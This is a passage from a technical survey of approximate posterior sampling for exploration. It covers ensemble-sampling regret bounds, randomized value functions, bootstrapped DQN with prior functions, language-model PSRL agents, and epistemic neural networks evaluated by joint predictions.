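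The learner's choices affect only how much time passes between observations. If enough of the Brownian motions are high throughout the period, then enough are high at every observation, whatever actions the learner takes. The proof ensures that at least a tenth of the models are always high enough. For 10,000 rounds and a failure probability of 0.01, its formula requires about 470 models for one direction. The number of models required grows with d when the guarantee is extended to a fine grid of directions, and from there to all directions.

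### Refreshing the ensemble

The grid of directions has to be very fine because the data can become much more informative in some directions than in others over T rounds. Hwang and Oh (2026), in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, limit this imbalance by replacing the perturbations whenever V has more than doubled in some direction since the last replacement. The learner keeps all its data and the estimate ŵ, and draws a new perturbation for every model from a normal distribution that matches the current V.

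Between refreshes, V changes by at most a factor of two, so the fineness of the grid no longer depends directly on T. The proof must cover every period between refreshes, but there are few of them, at most 38 with 10 features, 10,000 rounds and the theorem's settings. The required number of models falls to about d log d + d log log T, and the regret bound remains d<sup>3/2</sup>√T. For finite sets of A actions that do not depend on the learner's choices, a smaller refresh threshold gives a regret bound of d√(T log A), which is better when A is much smaller than e<sup>d</sup>.

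| Proof | Models needed | Regret, without logarithms | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, 2022 | AT/d | √(dT), Bayesian | finite |
| Janz and colleagues, 2023 | d log T | d<sup>5/2</sup>√T | any bounded set |
| Lee and Oh, 2024 | A log T | d<sup>3/2</sup>√T | finite |
| Janz and colleagues, 2026 | d log T | d<sup>3/2</sup>√T | any bounded set |
| Hwang and Oh, 2026 | d log d + d log log T | d<sup>3/2</sup>√T | any bounded set |

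Refreshing also helps when the learner does not know T in advance and has to enlarge the ensemble during learning. Earlier methods typically restart and discard their data when they enlarge it, which raised regret substantially in Hwang and Oh's simulations. Hwang and Oh's method can add models without restarting.

The refresh requires drawing a perturbation that matches V, which is the same computation as drawing from a widened posterior, the step ensembles are meant to avoid. Neural networks have no formula for this draw, so the nearest equivalent to the refresh would be to retrain every model on the full history with new noise.

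### Fewer models than dimensions

Janz and colleagues also proved in 2026 that an ensemble can be too small. Suppose the available actions form a ball of radius 1 and the number of models m is at most half the dimension d. Then for some true weights of length 1, with probability at least one half, regret after T rounds is at least T/4 for every T. This holds for any distribution of starting points and any amount of widening.

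The reason is that the learner never takes an action outside the span of its starting points, the set of all their weighted sums. The proof is by induction:

1. In a ball, the best action under a model points in the same direction as the model's weights. The first action is therefore a multiple of one of the starting points.
2. Suppose all actions so far lie in the span. Each model's weights are V<sup>−1</sup> times a weighted sum of its starting point and past actions, and that sum lies in the span.
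3. Multiplying a vector by V only adds multiples of past actions to it. V therefore maps the span onto itself, and so does V<sup>−1</sup>.
4. All the updated models lie in the span, and so does the next action.

With two features and one model, a learner whose starting point is to the north-east can only ever move north-east or south-west. If the true weights point north-west, its average reward is 0 instead of 1. The noise terms do not help because they change the weights only along directions the learner has already tried.

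If m ≤ d/2, then with probability at least one half, a randomly chosen direction has at most half of its squared length in the span. In that case, the best action in the span gives a reward of at most √(1/2) ≈ 0.71, so the learner loses at least 0.29 per round. The same argument applies to any m below d. With ten features, nine models and normally distributed starting points, the average loss is still at least 0.05 per round.

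The argument fails if the actions come from a finite list, because a model's best action on the list may lie outside the span. It also fails if the ensemble is refreshed, because the new perturbations point in new directions. The proof therefore does not rule out a refreshed ensemble with fewer than d/2 models, although Hwang and Oh's guarantee does not cover such an ensemble.

### From 276,000 models to 100

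The exact condition in the 2026 theorem of Janz and colleagues is m ≥ 2000·d·log(T/δ), where δ controls the probability of failure. For d = 10, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this gives

$$m \ge 2000 \times 10 \times \log(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 276{,}000.$$

In practice, ensembles often have 10 to 100 models. Lu and Van Roy simulated a problem with 100 features and 100 actions, where the reward came from a single artificial neuron. An ensemble of ten models had lower regret than the best-tuned ε-greedy, and with 50 models regret was lower by orders of magnitude. Both ensembles satisfy m ≤ d/2, but the lower bound does not apply because the 100 actions do not form a ball and the rewards are not linear.

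The condition guarantees the regret bound for ensembles of at least 276,000 models, but does not imply that smaller ones fail. Much of that number comes from simplifying the algebra. Before the last simplifications, the inequality in the proof requires only about 4,800 models for the same problem, with the smallest ridge penalty the theorem permits. The corresponding inequality in Hwang and Oh's paper requires about 4,000. The advantage of refreshing is clearer over longer horizons. For a billion rounds, the first inequality requires about 7,400 models and Hwang and Oh's requires about 4,100. The lower bound shows only that five models fail on some problems with ten features.

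Even for an ensemble that meets the condition, the theorem gives no useful guarantee at 10,000 rounds. It requires the models' spread to be about 500 times that of the posterior. With the constants from the proof, the regret bound is about 330 million, but total regret in this problem cannot exceed 20,000. The theorem establishes how regret and ensemble size grow with d and T, but it does not help in choosing m for a problem of this size.

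Simulations are more informative about that choice. Hwang and Oh tested both kinds of ensemble on a ball of actions over 10,000 rounds, using the formulas for m without their large constants:

| Features | Models with refreshing | Models without refreshing | Reduction in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 185 | 10% |
| 20 | 114 | 369 | 25% |
| 30 | 178 | 553 | 31% |
| 50 | 316 | 922 | 37% |

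Regret was similar for the two methods at every size. With 10 features, the ensemble had 185 models, about 2,000 times fewer than the theorem requires at the failure probability used in the simulations. However, each result averages ten runs with randomly drawn true weights, while the theorem covers every possible set of weights, including the least favourable.

All of these ensembles had more models than features. A reward model for RLHF can have thousands of features; one built on LLaMA 7B has 4,096. If those features stay fixed, the starting points of 100 linear reward models span at most 100 of the 4,096 dimensions. Such an ensemble may still explore well, because the responses to a prompt do not form a ball and may differ mainly in a few directions. But none of the upper bounds for arbitrary action sets covers an ensemble that small. If training also changes the features, neither the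 upper bounds nor the lower bound applies.

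## Approximate posterior sampling in deep reinforcement learning

The previous section used ensembles for bandits. In a video game or a robot task, actions have delayed consequences, and PSRL would have to sample a model of the whole environment and then find the best policy for it. Both steps take a lot of computation when the state is a screen of pixels.

Most deep versions of posterior sampling, such as the Langevin algorithm for reinforcement learning, sample an action-value function Q(s, a) directly, without first sampling a model of the environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes this option as needing less computation. The learner keeps the same sampled Q for the whole episode and takes the action with the highest value in each state.

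This shortcut has a theoretical drawback, because Bayes' rule needs the probability of the data under each hypothesis. Russo (2019) points out in *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* that a value function does not determine this probability. For example, an action with a value of 0.5 might always give a reward of 0.5, or it might give 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the probability of seeing a reward of 1 could be zero or one half. A posterior over environments would imply a posterior over value functions, but these methods do not maintain a posterior over environments.

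### Randomized least-squares value iteration

Osband, Van Roy and Wen (2014), in *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, proposed randomized least-squares value iteration (RLSVI). Like ensemble sampling, it fits a model to a noisy copy of the data, but it makes a new copy before every episode. In the form that Osband and colleagues later gave it, the learner adds a normal random number z<sub>i</sub> to each recorded reward r<sub>i</sub> and draws random weights w̃ from a prior. It then works backwards from the last step, starting with Q<sub>H+1</sub> = 0. At step h it finds the weights w that minimise

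$$\sum_i \Big(r_i + z_i + \max_{a'} Q_{h+1}(s_i', a') - w\cdot\phi(s_i,a_i)\Big)^2 + \frac{v}{\lambda}\lVert w - \tilde w\rVert^2,$$

and sets Q<sub>h</sub>(s, a) = w·φ(s, a). Here φ(s, a) is a vector of features, s<sub>i</sub>′ is the state that followed s<sub>i</sub>, v is the variance of the added noise and λ is the variance of the prior.

If the states and actions fit in a table and λ = v, the noise in the estimate for a state and action with n visits has variance v/(n + 1), so it shrinks as the learner tries that action in that state more often.

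The noise must also affect the value estimates at earlier steps. Suppose a corridor of familiar moves leads to an action the learner has tried only once. If the noise makes that action look valuable, the regression one step earlier uses the high value in its target, and so on back to the start, so the learner walks the whole corridor to try the action again. Noise that makes the action look bad does less harm, because the maximum in the target switches to another action. If the learner instead computed all values first and then added noise to each, the familiar moves at the start would get almost no noise, and the learner might never enter the corridor.

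When the environment has the same rules at every step, each recorded transition is used in the regressions for all H steps, and Osband and colleagues stress that the noise added to it must be the same in all of them. Otherwise the learner is optimistic about an action at some steps and pessimistic at others, and the noise partly cancels. If a policy takes an uncertain action ten times in an episode, shared noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives the policy's estimated value a standard deviation of 10, compared with only √10 ≈ 3.2 for independent noise at each step.

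### Regret bounds for randomized values

The posterior-sampling identity does not hold for RLSVI, because the sampled values do not have the same distribution as the true ones. Osband and colleagues instead show that if the true environment comes from independent Dirichlet priors and the noise has variance 3H², the sampled value of the starting state is, on average, at least the true optimal value. Expected regret is then at most the average amount by which the sampled value overstates the chosen policy's reward.

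Russo proved the first regret bound for RLSVI that holds on every fixed problem. The proof requires each sampled value function to have a reasonable chance of being optimistic, which takes much more noise than the Bayesian theorem uses. With 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, the noise on each recorded reward has a standard deviation of about 760 by episode 1,000, compared with 35 in the Bayesian theorem, although the total reward in an episode is at most 20. Russo compares part of this excess to the extra √d in worst-case bounds for linear Thompson sampling.

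*Near-Optimal Randomized Exploration for Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2021) closes the gap by using one random seed for the whole episode instead of one per step. If the estimates at all H steps are too low by σ, the total error is Hσ. Independent noise of size σ at each step has a total standard deviation of √H·σ, so it must be √H times larger to offset that error. Noise from a shared seed moves all the estimates together, so its total standard deviation is already Hσ and it does not need this increase.

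| Analysis | Kind of regret | Bound for K episodes, without logarithms | Excess over minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues | Bayesian, Dirichlet prior | H²√(SAK) | √H |
| Russo | worst case | H³S<sup>3/2</sup>√(AK) | SH<sup>3/2</sup> |
| *Near-Optimal Randomized Exploration* | worst case | √(SAH³K) | none |

These bounds apply to tabular problems whose transition probabilities may change from step to step. Ishfaq, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation*, perturb the data in a similar way and add a procedure that makes the sampled rewards optimistic. For linear problems with d features, their worst-case bound is √(d³H³T) over T steps, the same order as the bound for Langevin sampling. For more general classes of functions, their bound depends on a measure of the class's complexity. None of these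 results guarantees low regret for a deep network trained by gradient descent.

### Bootstrapped DQN

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates Q from stored experience, usually with ε-greedy exploration. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) gave the network several output branches, or heads, on top of shared layers that process the screen, each head with its own estimate of Q. At the start of each episode, the learner picks one head at random and acts greedily on its values until the episode ends.

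Each head also computes its training targets from an older copy of itself. For head k, the target after reward r and next state s′ is

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'} Q_k(s', a';\theta^-),$$

where γ < 1 discounts later rewards and θ<sup>−</sup> denotes the older weights. If one head overestimates a distant state, its values along the route to that state rise too, just as noise travels backwards in RLSVI.

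Training on targets drawn independently of the head would break this link. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show why with a single prediction X and an independent random target Y. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}(X-Y)^2 = (\mu_X-\mu_Y)^2 + \sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2,$$

which is smallest when X always equals the mean of Y. The uncertainty about the later state disappears after one step, even if the learner had estimated it perfectly.

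In the 2016 experiments on chains that require many consecutive moves to the right, only bootstrapped DQN performed well on longer chains. Two variants with the same network failed: one picked a new head at every step, and the other followed a majority vote of the heads. On 49 Atari games, bootstrapped DQN with ten heads reached human-level scores about 30 percent faster on average than DQN, with less than 20 percent more running time. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, bootstrapped DQN reached the first key after 20 million frames but did not learn properly from that success, while DQN found no reward in 200 million frames.

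The method is named after the statistical bootstrap, which trains each model on a random subset of the data. On Atari the size of the subset hardly mattered, so in the main experiments every head trained on all the data. The heads then differed mainly because they started from different random weights. Osband, Blundell and colleagues found that random initialization was enough in their tests but warned that it would not always be.

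### Prior functions

The training loss does not preserve the differences between the heads' random initial weights. If the learner has never seen a reward, a head can fit all its data perfectly by setting its output weights to zero, which makes it predict zero in unvisited states as well. If all the heads do this, their predictions are identical and give the learner no reason to explore. Resampling the data does not help, because every subset contains only zero rewards.

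The remedy of Osband and colleagues is to add to each trained network f a second network p, which has random weights and never changes:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_{\theta_k}(s,a) + \beta\,p_k(s,a).$$

The constant β scales this prior function. Training adjusts only θ<sub>k</sub>, but both the predictions and the targets use the whole sum. To predict zero in visited states, f must cancel βp<sub>k</sub> there. Training doesn't force f to cancel it exactly in unvisited states, so the heads' predictions still differ there. If each of ten heads independently has a 50% chance of overestimating an unvisited state's value, at least one overestimates it with probability 0.999, and the learner will eventually follow that head.

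For linear regression with normal noise, this construction gives exact posterior samples. Let σ² be the noise variance and λI the prior covariance of the weights. Draw w̃ from the prior, add fresh noise to the outcome for each input x<sub>i</sub> to get ỹ<sub>i</sub>, and find the θ that minimises

$$\sum_i\big(\tilde y_i - x_i\cdot(\tilde w+\theta)\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

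Here x·w̃ is the prior function and x·θ is the trained part. Substituting w = w̃ + θ gives the perturbed regression from ensemble sampling, with w̃ as the random starting point, so w̃ + θ is an exact posterior draw. A prior function in a linear model is therefore equivalent to a random starting point with a penalty for moving away from it.

Adding prior functions and penalising distance from the initial weights are not equivalent in a deep network, where a penalty on millions of weights may have little effect on the outputs. Osband and colleagues compared the two methods on the grid from the section on exact posteriors, with treasure always in the chest, using ensembles of 20 small networks and grids of up to 60 × 60. Ensembles with prior functions solved the large grids, and their learning time on an N × N grid grew roughly as N³. Ensembles that penalised distance from the initial weights,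 or had no prior mechanism, did not scale to large grids.

The advantage also appeared in a task with too many states to list in a table. A cart had to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it near the centre, with a penalty for moving and a reward only for success. The ensemble with prior functions learned the task, while DQN, the ensemble without them and a leading continuous-control algorithm never achieved a positive reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the scale β strongly affected exploration, although that test used only three runs per setting.

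The linear result covers a single regression on data that do not depend on the noise. In reinforcement learning, the targets depend on the network's own estimates, and the ensemble reuses its random choices while collecting data. The deep version also resamples transitions instead of adding normal noise. A prior function is still a sensible way to keep the ensemble's predictions varied, but its random network need not reflect anyone's beliefs about the task.

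### Sampling a learned model

Sampling a model of the environment avoids the problem of the missing likelihood. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Posterior Sampling* (Fan and Ming, 2020) trains a neural network to predict what happens next, treats its last hidden layer as fixed features and applies Bayesian linear regression to them. The posterior over the output weights is then normal and easy to sample. The method chooses actions by model predictive control, which searches for a good sequence of actions in the sampled model, takes the first action and searches again at the next step. The method needed fewer interactions with the environment than earlier model-based methods on standard control tasks.

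Sasso, Conserva and Rauber (2023), in *Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended this approach to Atari. They identify planning as the main obstacle, because each sampled model calls for a costly new search that keeps too little from earlier ones. Their algorithm, PSDRL, reduces the cost in two ways:

- One network compresses each screen into a short vector z, and another predicts the next vector and the reward. Planning then takes place among these vectors instead of among images.
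- A value network V stays in use when the sampled model changes. Under the current sample, training moves V(z) towards the highest value over actions of r̂ + γV(ẑ′), where r̂ is the predicted reward and ẑ′ the predicted next vector.

On Atari, PSDRL did significantly better than bootstrapped DQN with prior functions. It was competitive in both data efficiency and computational efficiency with DreamerV2, a leading model-based method of the time.

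PSDRL still departs from PSRL in ways that could affect exploration. It samples only the output weights, so it ignores uncertainty about the features, and it assumes deterministic transitions. It also draws a new model after a fixed number of steps instead of once per episode. Since V still reflects earlier samples, the policy may not be optimal for the current one, although the regret proofs for PSRL require it to be. Solving every sampled model from scratch would fix this, but would require the computation that PSDRL is designed to avoid.

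### PSRL carried out by language models

Some tasks are easier to describe in words than with a table or a vector. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, use language models for the steps of PSRL. The "posterior" is a text that describes what the learner knows about the environment and how uncertain it is. In each episode,

1. one model reads this text and writes a specific hypothesis about the environment,
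2. a second model chooses actions that are optimal if the hypothesis is true, and
3. a third model reads the record of the episode and rewrites the text.

In the word game Wordle, for example, the hypothesis is a possible target word. None of the models is instructed to explore. Arumugam and Griffiths compared this system with other language-model agents and, where possible, with exact Thompson sampling or PSRL.

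| Task | Language model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with five arms, 100 rounds | GPT-4o | lower regret than exact Thompson sampling at the best temperature |
| Customer service, 20 rounds | GPT-4o | far better than other agents if the prior included the true solution |
| Lock with 720 possible codes, 8 attempts | GPT-4o | lower regret than other agents |
| Wordle, 6 attempts | GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 | lower regret than other agents using the same model |
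| RiverSwim, 3 states | GPT-4o | nearly linear regret |
| RiverSwim, 3 states | o1-mini | about the same regret as exact PSRL |
| RiverSwim, 4 states | o1-mini | linear regret |

The bandit result comes from only 20 runs, and exploring too little does less harm over 100 rounds than over a longer period. In the customer service task, GPT-4o's own list of possible causes sometimes omitted the true one, but even then no other agent did significantly better.

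On RiverSwim, the models made errors in all three steps. When updating the text, GPT-4o occasionally dropped a transition that the learner needed to reach the large reward. With four states, o1-mini kept accurate counts, but its hypotheses still gave noticeable probability to transitions that did not exist, some with invented rewards. Even when the hypothesis was close to the truth, the model choosing actions often went for the small reward nearby. These models date from 2024, and o1-mini did better than GPT-4o on the three-state version, which suggests that stronger models would make fewer such errors.

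Arumugam and Griffiths acknowledge that the text is not a Bayesian posterior in the statistical sense. In the bandit, it can still contain enough information to determine the exact posterior, because they described each arm's prior as a beta distribution and the updating model kept counts of successes and failures.

Sampling from that posterior is a separate problem. Suppose one arm has had six successes in ten pulls and a second has had four in ten. Under uniform priors, an exact draw favours the second arm about 20 percent of the time. A language model that always gives values near the two posterior means would never favour it, although each value would look plausible on its own. Arumugam and Griffiths found that at temperature 1, the usual setting, the model's draws often led to nearly greedy choices. A temperature of 1.2 brought exploration closer to exact Thompson sampling. But temperature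 changes the probabilities of words rather than the spread of a beta distribution, so the right setting may differ between tasks and as data accumulate.

Posterior sampling is easier for the lock, because its feedback rules codes out with certainty and the exact posterior gives equal probability to those that remain. Any code that fits the feedback is a plausible hypothesis, but it is a posterior sample only if the model picks each remaining code with equal probability, which the prompts do not guarantee.

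For a small bandit, one can check the sampling step by running it many times on the same text and comparing how often it selects each arm with the exact posterior probability that the arm is best. If the difference does not shrink as data accumulate, the regret guarantee for approximate sampling contains a term that grows linearly. In Wordle or customer service, the text does not define exact probabilities, so the evidence for the method is its measured regret.

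## Epistemic neural networks and joint predictions

An ensemble can represent only as many hypotheses as it has models. In *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021), a single network takes a second, random input, and each value of that input gives a different hypothesis. The paper evaluates such networks by how well they predict several outcomes together, because a learner cannot determine what is worth exploring from accurate predictions of single outcomes alone.

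### The epistemic index

An ordinary network computes an output f<sub>θ</sub>(x) from an input x and weights θ. An epistemic neural network (ENN) consists of a function f<sub>θ</sub>(x, z) and a fixed reference distribution P<sub>Z</sub> from which the second input z, called the epistemic index, is drawn. Variation in the output at x across values of z represents uncertainty that more data could remove, and if there is no variation, the only remaining uncertainty is noise. To apply Thompson sampling, the learner draws one z from P<sub>Z</sub> and takes the action that looks best under f<sub>θ</sub>(·, z).

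An ensemble of K networks is an ENN in which P<sub>Z</sub> is uniform over the whole numbers from 1 to K and f<sub>θ</sub>(x, z) is the output of network z. A hypermodel is an ENN in which one network turns z into the weights of another. In a linear hypermodel, these weights are a + Bz, for a trained vector a and matrix B. If z contains ten numbers, a linear hypermodel has eleven times as many parameters as the network whose weights it produces.

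A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weights of a base network, so every draw is a network of that form. ENNs don't have this restriction. Osband and colleagues prove that an ENN can reproduce the predictions of any Bayesian neural network, but not the other way round. For example, a base network that computes θ·x always outputs zero at x = 0. An ENN that computes θ·x + cz can vary there, which no distribution over θ can reproduce. ENNs also need not follow Bayes' rule, and developers usually train them by ordinary gradient descent.

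### The epinet

The epinet is a small network that developers can add to a large one, even after the large one has finished training. The combined output is

$$f_\theta(x,z) = \underbrace{\mu_\zeta(x)}_{\text{base network}} + \underbrace{\sigma^L_\eta\big(\mathrm{sg}[\phi_\zeta(x)],z\big)}_{\text{learnable part}} + \underbrace{\sigma^P\big(\mathrm{sg}[\phi_\zeta(x)],z\big)}_{\text{fixed prior part}}.$$

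- The base network μ makes an ordinary prediction that does not depend on z. The epinet receives features φ from it, such as the values in its last hidden layer.
- The symbol sg stands for "stop gradient". Training treats the features as constants when it adjusts the epinet, so errors in the epinet's output do not alter the layers that compute them. Osband and colleagues found that this made good results on new data more reliable.
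- The learnable part is a small network that takes φ and z, produces a vector as long as z for each output, and multiplies it by z. It typically starts close to zero.
- The prior part is a prior function that depends on z. In one version it consists of eight small random networks, and the eight numbers in z determine how much each contributes.

The base network has to process each input only once, however many values of z the learner tries. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Osband and colleagues added an epinet with an index of 30 numbers to a trained image classifier. The combined network predicted groups of labels better than an ensemble of 100 classifiers did, and had fewer parameters than two of those classifiers. It predicted single labels about as well as the original classifier.

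The training loss scores one label at a time, averaged over random values of z. Training with this loss can still produce useful joint predictions because the prior part keeps the output varied where data are scarce. For linear regression with normal noise, Osband and colleagues prove that an epinet's draws approach exact posterior draws as D, the dimension of the index z, increases. Their proof replaces the separate noise terms of ensemble sampling with noise σc<sub>i</sub>·z added to the outcome of example i, where c<sub>i</sub> is a fixed random unit vector. The noise terms for two examples have a correlation of typical size 1/√D, or about 0.35 for D = 8 and 0.18 for D = 30.

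The image experiments omitted this noise, which may do little harm because image labels are rarely ambiguous. With noisier labels, omitting it could make the approximate posterior too narrow.

### Why marginal predictions do not suffice

A marginal prediction gives the probability of one outcome. A joint prediction gives the probability of several outcomes together. If q<sub>θ</sub>(y | x, z) is the probability that an ENN gives to outcome y for a particular z, its joint prediction for τ outcomes is

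$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_Z}\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{\tau} q_\theta(y_t \mid x_t, z)\Big].$$

Because all the outcomes share the same z, the joint prediction can represent their dependence on a common unknown. An ordinary network has no z, so its joint prediction is the product of its marginals.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows that perfect marginal predictions can lead to poor decisions. In one example, a service recommends two films to a user who is equally likely to be one of two types. One type is almost certain to enjoy film 1 and dislike film 2, and the other type has the opposite tastes. Films 3 and 4 appeal more evenly to the two types, and the user has a 62 percent chance on average of enjoying each. A service that used only the marginals would recommend films 3 and 4, and the user would enjoy at least one of them with probability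 0.87. With films 1 and 2, that probability is almost 1, although the user has only a 50 percent chance of enjoying each.

Their bandit example concerns exploration. There are A actions. The first A − 1 are known to be fair coins, which pay 1 or 0 with equal probability. The last action either always pays 1 or always pays 0, and the two cases are equally likely. The marginal prediction is one half for every action, but the joint predictions for two trials differ:

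| Payoffs in two trials | Fair coin | Last action |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1, then 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0, then 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0, then 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The second column shows that one trial of a fair coin gives no information about the next, while the third shows that one trial of the last action reveals everything about it. The best plan is to try the last action first, keep it if the reward is 1, and otherwise switch to any coin. This plan has an expected regret of 0.25, because half the time the learner loses 0.5 in the first round.

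Exact Thompson sampling draws a mean of 0 or 1 for the last action, so it tries that action with probability one half in each round until it learns the true mean. Its expected regret over a long run is 0.5, regardless of the number of actions. A learner that has only the marginals must choose at random among A actions that look identical until it picks the last one. Its expected regret is A/4, or 250 for 1,000 actions.

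An ENN can represent the difference with a single random number z. For the coins, the predicted chance of a payoff is 0.5 for every z. For the last action, it is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

Wen and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction, that good joint predictions are enough for low regret. Their version of Thompson sampling simulates τ outcomes for every action from the approximate joint prediction. It then draws the actions' success rates from the exact posterior given those simulated outcomes, and takes the action with the highest rate. If the KL divergence from the exact joint prediction to the approximate one averages at most ε in each round, then

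$$\text{Bayesian regret} \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 AT\log A} + \Big(\frac{A}{\sqrt{2\tau}} + \sqrt{2\varepsilon}\Big)T.$$

The first term is a known bound for exact Thompson sampling. The other two grow in proportion to T unless the predictions improve. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the first term is about 340. For each of the other two to be that small, τ must be at least about 43,000 and ε below 0.0006. The bound is useless unless τ exceeds A²/2, which is 50 for ten actions and 500,000 for a thousand. The experiments below score predictions of only ten outcomes, so the theorem does not explain their results.

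### Joint log-loss

Marginal log-loss is −log P̂(y), averaged over test outcomes. Joint log-loss is the same quantity for a group of outcomes:

$$-\log \hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} -\log \hat P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The sum on the right is the loss from predicting the outcomes one by one and updating after each. Joint log-loss therefore measures how well a model would learn from new data. Suppose the last action in the bandit gives a reward of 1 ten times in a row. A model that treats the rewards as independent fair coin flips has a joint log-loss of 10 log 2 ≈ 6.9. A model with the correct joint prediction has the same marginal log-loss, but its joint log-loss is only log 2 ≈ 0.7, because after the first reward it predicts the other nine with certainty.

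This measure stops working if the test inputs are unrelated. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, illustrate the problem with a bag of coins of unknown bias. If a test tosses ten randomly chosen coins out of 1,000, the chance that any coin appears twice is under 5 percent. Without a repeat, no toss helps to predict another, so the joint score adds nothing to the marginal scores. In a simple logistic regression with five or more features, even joint scores on groups of 10,000 random inputs did not clearly distinguish the correct model from one that always predicts 50 percent.

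Dyadic sampling avoids this by choosing two inputs at random and then filling a group of ten with random repeats of those two. The model has to predict that labels for the same input are related, and also how informative one input's labels are about the other's. If the group repeated only one input, a model that ignored its input and assumed that every input had the same unknown label probabilities would get a perfect score.

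*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares common methods on artificial classification problems, whose labels come from random neural networks. The inputs have only two features, so groups of ten random inputs are informative without dyadic sampling. The table gives each method's average KL divergence from the true probabilities:

| Method | One label | Ten labels together |
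|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout (switches off random units) | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational inference | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The first four methods were almost indistinguishable by either measure. Prior functions reduced the ensemble's joint error by a quarter and left its marginal error unchanged. Langevin sampling did best, but required orders of magnitude more computation. The 2022 paper repeated the comparison on ten real datasets, using dyadic sampling. Joint scores on artificial and real data had a correlation of 0.94 across the seven methods.

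### Do better joint predictions lead to better decisions?

Osband and colleagues tested this in *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023). The learner chose among 1,000 actions, each represented by a random vector of 100 numbers, and a random neural network set each action's probability of giving a reward of 1. They ran Thompson sampling with draws from each of six types of network for 50,000 steps and averaged the results over 30 random seeds. The epinet had the lowest regret, and it beat large ensembles with orders of magnitude less computation.

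They then compared regret in the bandit with prediction quality on the Neural Testbed. Bandit performance had a correlation of 0.73 (interval 0.65 to 0.81) with the quality of joint predictions and −0.01 (interval −0.23 to 0.21) with the quality of marginal predictions.

The second figure is less surprising than it looks, because most of the networks made equally good marginal predictions after tuning. Their marginal scores varied too little to predict much. These scores are therefore no use for choosing among these methods, though a network with much worse marginal predictions would presumably also make worse decisions. The first figure comes from many runs but only six types of network. The types with prior functions did well on both measures, so some other benefit of prior functions could account for part of the correlation.

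The same paper tested the networks on bsuite, a collection of small reinforcement learning tasks that each target a particular skill. The ENN estimated the action-value function Q, and the learner drew a new z for each episode. Performance again correlated with the quality of joint predictions on the testbed, but not strongly with the quality of marginal predictions.

The networks differed most on DeepSea, a version of the treasure-chest grid that requires deep exploration. Only the epinet and the ensemble with prior functions consistently solved large grids. The hypermodel explored better than the remaining networks but failed on the hardest tasks. Dropout and an ensemble without prior functions did about as well as a single network, which explored very poorly.

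The epinet handled changes in reward size less well than other methods. Osband and colleagues link this to the scale of its prior function, which has to match the range of plausible values. For bsuite, they set the scale of all prior functions automatically, using 100 steps of random actions. This may fail when random actions never reach a reward.

Tuning the prior scale on ordinary validation loss, which measures only marginal predictions, would tend to lead to too small a prior and too little exploration. In the 2021 experiments with epinets, a smaller prior scale improved marginal predictions, but joint predictions got worse if the scale was either too small or too large.

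### Doubts about the measure

Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020), in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, argued that joint likelihoods add little because marginal likelihoods almost entirely determine them. They proposed measuring the predicted correlations between outcomes instead. The bag of coins supports their observation for random groups of inputs in high dimensions. Dyadic sampling addresses this by choosing inputs whose labels are related, but the score then depends on an artificial choice of test inputs.

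The 2022 paper acknowledges that a model could do very well on dyadic tests but very badly on the full joint distribution, for example by exploiting the exact repetition of inputs. On ImageNet, Osband and colleagues checked for this by randomly cropping and flipping each repeated image, and the epinet kept its large advantage.

In *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning*, Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022) object that dyadic sampling tests only how a model updates on two fixed points. They propose a harder test, in which a model must use its joint predictions to learn from new examples without retraining. They tested a dropout network on images of handwritten digits, adding five labelled examples at a time. With especially informative examples, updating through joint predictions lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, while retraining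 raised it by 2.0. With random examples, updating made no difference and retraining raised accuracy by 1.8 points. Dropout also does badly on the testbed, so this is evidence against dropout more than against joint predictions. The test would be more informative with an epinet.

*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) raises a more general objection. It argues that most systems average over their hypotheses before they act, so the value of their decisions depends on the quality of that single averaged prediction. This is right for a one-off choice whose payoff depends on one outcome, but it does not apply to Thompson sampling, which acts on one hypothesis at a time so that it can learn for later rounds.

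### Tests from 2025

Drug discovery is a more practical test, because chemists make and measure molecules in batches. Molecules that are promising for the same reason may all fail together, so choosing a good batch depends on joint predictions. In *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) compared epinets with different prior parts. On artificial data, the epinets had similar marginal losses but different joint losses. The best joint predictions came from the epinet whose prior part they had first trained to imitate random functions from a Gaussian process.

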